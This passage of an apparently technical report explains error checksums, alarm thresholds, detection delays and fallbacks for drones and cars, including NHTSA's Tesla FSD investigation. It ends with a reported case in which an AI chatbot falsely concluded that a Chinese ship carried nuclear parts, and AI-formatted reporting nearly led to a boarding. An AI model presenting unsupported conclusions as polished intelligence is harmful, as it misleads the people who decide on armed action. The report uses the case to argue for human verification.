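1. Add up the columns of the result: 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72.
2. Add up the columns of A, which gives 4 and 6, and multiply this short row by B: 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.
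3. Compare the two pairs of numbers.

In exact arithmetic, they always match. If a fault changes the 50 to 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, and the check fails.

The mismatch shows that an entry in the second column is 8 too large. The same check on the rows should give 41 and 93, but the second row adds up to 101. The wrong entry must therefore be where the second row and second column meet, and subtracting 8 restores the 50. *V-ABFT* (2026) locates the error with a second sum instead, multiplying each entry by its position before adding. For the second row, this should give 1 × 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but it gives 159. Dividing this excess of 16 by the excess of 8 in the ordinary sum gives position 2.

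For two square matrices with n rows, the multiplication takes about n³ steps and the column check about 3n². With 4,096 rows, the check adds 0.07% to the arithmetic. It may add a larger percentage to the running time, because the chip has to read the matrices again.

### Why small errors pass

Computers round numbers, so the sums don't match exactly. In bfloat16, numbers between 32 and 64 come in steps of 0.25, so the chip stores 50.1 as 50. Suppose a column has 4,096 entries, all near 50. The rounding errors partly cancel out, but the column's sum is still typically off by about 4.6. Each multiplication has 4,096 columns to check, so an operator who wants at most one false alarm per million multiplications has to set the tolerance at about 29. The check then misses a fault that changes one entry from 50 to 58, which would be obvious in the small example, but it still catches one that changes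 the entry to 100.

Engineers used to calculate the tolerance from the number of products in each sum multiplied by the number format's relative rounding error. Their formula holds only if this figure is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, the figure is 0.0005 with 32-bit numbers but 32 with bfloat16. Khosla therefore measured the disagreement in about 80 million row checks from 20,000 fault-free multiplications, then fitted a curve to the largest values to find the tolerance that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. That rate is an extrapolation, since 20,000 multiplications are too few to observe it.

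Khosla then flipped bits in the results:

| Flipped bits | Caught |
|---|---|
| One exponent bit | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| The sign bit | 155 of 200 (78%) |
| Any of the three lowest mantissa bits | 0 of 600 |

Khosla set a target of 90% for exponent bits before collecting any data, and the check fell short of it. An early version of the analysis counted some checks as passed when their result was not a finite number. This understated detection by up to 14 percentage points for some kinds of bit flip. A monitor with the same mistake would miss the most obvious errors.

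Real defects may be harder to detect than these flips. Khosla cites an experiment in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) that tried a checksum using 32-bit numbers on 15 production machines known to be faulty. The checksum missed the corruption on 14 of them, apparently because the errors were small compared with the matrices.

A small error may not matter. *ReaLM* (2025) ignores errors that a language model can absorb, and uses both the size and frequency of errors to determine when to repeat a calculation. This saves time, but the designer has to know how much error the task can tolerate, which may be less for a landing than for a chat.

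Some models store their numbers as small integers, which avoids the rounding problem. Integer sums are exact, so the check needs no tolerance and can detect an error of 1. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* points out that the check has to run before the chip converts the sums back to ordinary numbers, because the conversion loses the exact error.

A checksum covers only the multiplication, whatever the format. If the 8 in matrix B has already turned into a 9 in memory, the second column of the result and the check both add up to 78, because both use the wrong 9. Anthropic's shortcut failed after the multiplications, while the software was finding the most probable tokens, so no matrix checksum would have detected the error.

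## Deciding whether to act: thresholds, delay and fallback

A trust check only indicates that data may be corrupted, so the drone still has to decide whether to land. The right choice depends on how likely corruption is, how much harm a bad landing would do, and what the drone could do instead.

### How much doubt is too much

Let p be the probability that the drone's inputs are corrupted. Three other numbers, all on the same scale, describe the stakes:

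- G is the gain from acting on sound inputs.
- L is the loss from acting on corrupted ones.
- C is the cost of the fallback, whether or not the inputs were sound.

On average, acting yields (1 − p)G − pL and the fallback yields −C, so acting is better when

p < (G + C) / (G + L)

Suppose a delivery is worth 1, flying back with the parcel is worth −1, and landing with corrupted inputs is worth −999 because the drone may hit somebody. The drone should then land only if the probability that its inputs are corrupted is below 2/1,000, or 0.2%. A worse fallback justifies a higher limit. If the drone's only alternative were to come down in the street, which is worth −50, the limit would be 5.1%.

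L can't be measured, because it assigns a number to how bad an injury is. A designer can at least check how much the limit depends on it. If L is ten times larger, the limit falls to about 0.02%.

### What an alarm means

Suppose 1 landing in 10,000 has corrupted inputs. A check catches 99% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. A million landings then look like this:

| Inputs | Alarm | No alarm |
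|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 99 | 1 |
| Sound | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are true, so the chance of corruption after an alarm is 0.98%. That is nearly five times the limit, so the drone should fly back even though 99 alarms in 100 are false. Without an alarm, the chance is about one in a million, and the drone should land.

With this rule, the average result per landing is 0.979. Without the check, the drone would always land, because 0.01% is below the limit, and the average would be 0.900. A perfect check would raise the average to 0.9998. False alarms account for nearly all of the difference between 0.979 and 0.9998.

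This conclusion depends heavily on the corruption and false-alarm rates. If only 1 landing in 100,000 has corrupted inputs, the chance of corruption after an alarm is 0.1%, and the drone should ignore the alarm. It should also ignore alarms if the false-alarm rate is above 4.9%. A designer who can't estimate the corruption rate to within a factor of ten therefore can't tell whether the drone should obey the alarm. Al-Eryani points out that corruption by an attacker has no rate at all, which is a reason to plan for the worst reading an attacker could produce instead of estimating a corruption rate.

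Even when a weak check raises no alarm, the output may still be too uncertain to act on. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the network misread about 18% of the pictures that passed all three checks. With an error limit of 0.2%, an aircraft should not act on one such picture alone.

### Why people stop responding to alarms

At 1,000 landings a day, the check in this example produces about ten false alarms a day and one true alarm every ten days. An operator who overrides an alarm saves the delivery 99 times in 100. The operator therefore learns from experience that overriding works, although the average loss is 7.8 higher than from obeying. An operator who overrides half of the alarms at random reduces the protection from 99% of corrupted landings to just under 50%.

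In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive-care beds in 31 days. Of the 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms that they examined, 89% were false. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when there had been more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. This is consistent with alarm fatigue but doesn't prove it, because the nurses may have had good reasons to treat some alarms as less urgent.

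A second check can filter alarms before they reach a person. Suppose the drone hovers after an alarm and runs a second check with the same error rates but independent mistakes. If that check also raises an alarm, the chance of corruption rises to about 50%, and the drone flies back. If it doesn't, the chance drops back to 0.01%, and the drone lands. The operator now sees one alarm every five days, and half of them are true, but the two checks miss 2% of corrupted landings instead of 1%.

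Snow on the lawn would probably trigger two picture checks alike, so the second check should use different evidence, such as the laser.

### The time available

Even a true alarm is useless if it comes too late. The requirement is

detection delay + response time < time to harm

where the response time runs from the alarm until the drone is out of danger. Suppose the drone takes 2 seconds to detect a barometer fault with the cumulative-sum test and 1 second to stop. At 2 metres a second, it can descend up to 6 metres in that time, so it can rely on the check only while it is more than 6 metres above the grass. Doubling the test's limit would reduce false alarms, but detection would then take about 4 seconds and the distance would grow to 10 metres. The other way to meet the requirement is to slow down. At half a metre a second, the original 3 seconds cover only 1.5 metres.

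A monitor that estimates the state from a window of past readings may return the state as it was at the start of that window. With ten readings at ten a second, the estimate is 0.9 seconds old before the monitor decides anything. Al-Eryani counts this lag as part of the delay, and notes that tuning a monitor for fewer false alarms uses up the same safety margin as the delay does.

People can take far longer. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes how a US Navy ship mistook Navy jets for missiles and fired on them. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." According to the Navy's investigation, the officer on watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

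A car whose cameras are obscured may have only a second or two before it must brake. Suppose a car at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, drives into dust with a stationary vehicle 120 metres ahead. Braking to a stop at 7 metres per second squared takes 30² / (2 × 7) = 64 metres. The car covers the other 56 metres in 1.9 seconds. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car has 0.4 seconds to detect that its cameras are obscured and sound a warning.

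### Tesla's visibility check

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether a check of this kind in Tesla's cars works, and whether it works in time. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes under the driver's supervision and relies only on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

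NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 because of four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026, there were nine such crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

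The fatal crash happened in November 2023 and killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the visibility check the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. That does not establish that the update would have prevented those three, and it apparently would have made no difference in the other six. In March, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

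We can't tell from nine crashes how often the check fails, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often it has warned drivers correctly. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Jalopnik describes as often the final step before a recall. It covers 3,203,754 vehicles. In July, the agency sent Tesla a letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that in effect asks for the car's delay budget. For each condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver, NHTSA wants to know how much time passes

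- between the moment the obstruction comes into view and the moment FSD recognises it,
- between recognition and the decision to stay engaged or disengage,
- between detection and any alert to the driver, and
- between the alert and disengagement.

The agency also asks how long before each crash the last visibility alert came. Neither document gives values for these intervals.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks for the numbers of true alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the check, and for any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false detections and the unnecessary braking they caused. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA asks why. A less prominent alert might keep drivers from starting to ignore alerts if most are false, but they might also take longer to notice a true one.

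On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla claimed that a technique called direct photon-counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA asks for a technical description, test results, a list of the cars that have it and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. NHTSA's two documents include no evidence for the claim. Better processing could help where the camera recorded detail that the software used to discard, but it can't restore detail that dust kept from reaching the sensor.

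Radar would at least have different weaknesses from a camera's. Jalopnik quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying the cameras had become so good that radar only added noise. Yet Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", and the agency now wants everything connected with it. NHTSA also asks whether a list of public statements is accurate, including Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to a post that said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

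Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. By early October, neither a recall nor a decision to close the case had become public.

### What each fallback needs

| Fallback | What has to be true for it to be safe |
|---|---|
| Drop the suspect sensor | It is the faulty one, and the others are enough to work out the state. |
| Switch to a simpler controller | That controller can still recover from the present state, and its own inputs are sound. |
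| Stop | Standing still is safe here, for as long as it lasts. |
| Hand over to a person | The person has the information, time and authority to act. |

Dropping a sensor disturbs the operation least, but it can make matters worse. The Airbus near Bilbao rejected its only working angle-of-attack sensor.

Runtime assurance works by switching to a simpler controller, as in the simulated mobile network. Al-Eryani traces the idea to the Simplex design by Seto and colleagues and by Sha. The approach lets engineers verify only the simpler controller and the switching rule, which are small enough to examine thoroughly. The drone's simpler controller might be able only to hover, climb and descend slowly.

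A monitor has to switch to the simpler controller while that controller can still recover. If the controller can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1 metre to stop a drone descending at 2 metres per second. If the monitor switches half a metre above the lawn, the drone will hit the ground even though the monitor followed its rule.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with something. It recommends moving to whichever state has the least risk for the task. For example, a robot carrying a full tray might put it down before stopping.

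A car can be in danger just by standing still. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, reports a fatal rear-end collision in Mesa with a Tesla Model 3 that was stopped on the freeway with driver assistance engaged. Whatever made that car stop, a check that stops a car in a traffic lane every time the sun is low would create a new hazard. C in the formula above would then include the chance of such a crash, which would raise the limit for p.

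Handing over to a person works only if that person can act. The survey lists the same three needs for this as the table. The drone's operator can't take over usefully with 2 seconds left and a screen showing the wrong height.

### Fallbacks that depend on the corrupted signal

A fallback can fail for the same reason as the action it replaces. Suppose the drone detects that its position doesn't make sense and flies back to the depot. If the cause is the forged satellite signal from behind the hedge, the drone also navigates home by the false position, and the forger can steer it anywhere. Hovering is also unsafe if the drone uses satellites to hold its place. Descending slowly using the laser doesn't depend on satellites, but the garden has to be clear.

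On Qantas flight 72, the computer fell back on a remembered value, then accepted the next false reading. A fallback can also depend on what it backs up in less visible ways. According to the 2026 survey, backup components may share software, communication links, calibration or a power supply with the parts they are meant to replace.

Designers can look for this by listing everything each fallback uses and comparing the list with the signals that could have triggered it. For the drone, the result might look like this:

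| Fallback | Position from satellites | Height from barometer | Laser | Radio link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the depot | Needed | Needed | – | – |
| Hover with the camera | – | Needed | – | – |
| Descend slowly | – | – | Needed | – |
| Ask the operator | – | – | – | Needed |

An alarm about satellite position should then never trigger a return to the depot. If the false satellite height has already corrupted the barometric height, hovering at a fixed height is also unreliable, because the drone may climb or sink as the correction changes.

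### When the monitor itself fails

According to Al-Eryani, Kaczmarek treats a monitor as an imperfect sensor with three measured properties: its miss rate, its false alarm rate, and the distribution of its detection delays. Kaczmarek uses these to derive an upper limit on the risk of failure over a given period.

Delays matter because an alarm that comes too late is as useless as a miss. Suppose a monitor eventually detects 99% of corrupted inputs, but one in ten of these alarms comes too late. It then prevents harm in only 89.1% of cases. If 1 landing in 10,000 has corrupted inputs, the chance that at least one landing in 1,000 has corrupted inputs and no timely alarm is 1.1%. Counting only the misses would give 0.1%.

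This calculation doesn't account for an attacker, and it assumes that the monitor is running. A crashed monitor raises no alarms, so a crash looks the same as a day without faults. The drone can guard against this by requiring a fresh "all clear" message several times a second and treating silence as an alarm. But a faulty monitor could still send "all clear" whatever happens. The operator can catch this, like any other constant answer, by testing the monitor on a known bad input, such as a recorded flight with a frozen barometer.

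### Writing the rule down

"Stop if the height looks wrong" is too vague to test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* ties any claim that a machine is safe to a particular configuration, task, environment and division of authority, with evidence for that combination. Applied to a monitored condition, this means that engineers have to state what the monitor compares, in what circumstances and what must follow. A rule for the drone might specify the following:

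| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Descent over a mapped garden, with this model of laser and barometer |
| Signals | Laser height and uncorrected barometric height |
| Limit | A difference of more than 4.7 metres |
| Persistence | Five comparisons in a row, or about half a second |
| Deadline | The drone stops descending within 1 more second |
| Response | Hover with the camera, then ask the operator |
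| Return to normal | Only the operator can resume the landing, after comparing both heights with the map |

Each line prevents a failure. Without the persistence requirement, a single raindrop could stop the landing. Without the last line, the drone might resume whenever the two heights briefly agreed, then stop again, and repeat this until its battery ran low.

Engineers can also use these numbers to test the whole rule. Detecting the fault takes half a second and stopping takes 1 second, so the drone descends for 1.5 seconds, or at most 3 metres. The rule can therefore protect the drone down to 3 metres above the lawn. After a significant change, such as a noisier barometer, engineers would have to recalculate the numbers.

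### An AI-generated claim about a ship's cargo

When a decision can wait a few hours, the fallback is often to have a person examine the evidence. This seems to have stopped US forces from boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's questions. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that US Central Command, which is responsible for the region, did not immediately comment.

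Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out the sequence:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
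4. The military sent up aircraft, and armed personnel prepared to board.
5. Officials examined the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

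The analyst had the first chance to catch the error but missed it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that commanders treated the claim as accurate once it was in the usual format. A second AI step had improved the report's appearance without adding evidence, so someone who reviewed only the finished report would have had little reason to doubt it. The review that caught the error went back to the original intelligence.

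Ynetnews reports that officials decided to look more closely at the report only shortly before the planned operation, so it may have been luck that they did so in time. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed which verification steps, if any, the report had gone through before then. Officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information. One source said this was not the only such error.

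Boarding a ship on a false claim could have led to an armed confrontation, so L in the threshold formula is very large, while a few hours' delay usually does little harm because a cargo ship moves slowly. Even slight doubt would therefore justify having someone other than the analyst read the manifest before any aircraft take off. For that check to be possible, the report would have to mark which statements came from a chatbot and identify the documents behind them.

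A single success is weak evidence of how often human review catches such errors, because an error that nobody catches may never become known. In the strike on the school in Minab, the record was out of date and the missiles hit. According to Military Times, investigators were still waiting for an official answer on whether a person had verified that target.
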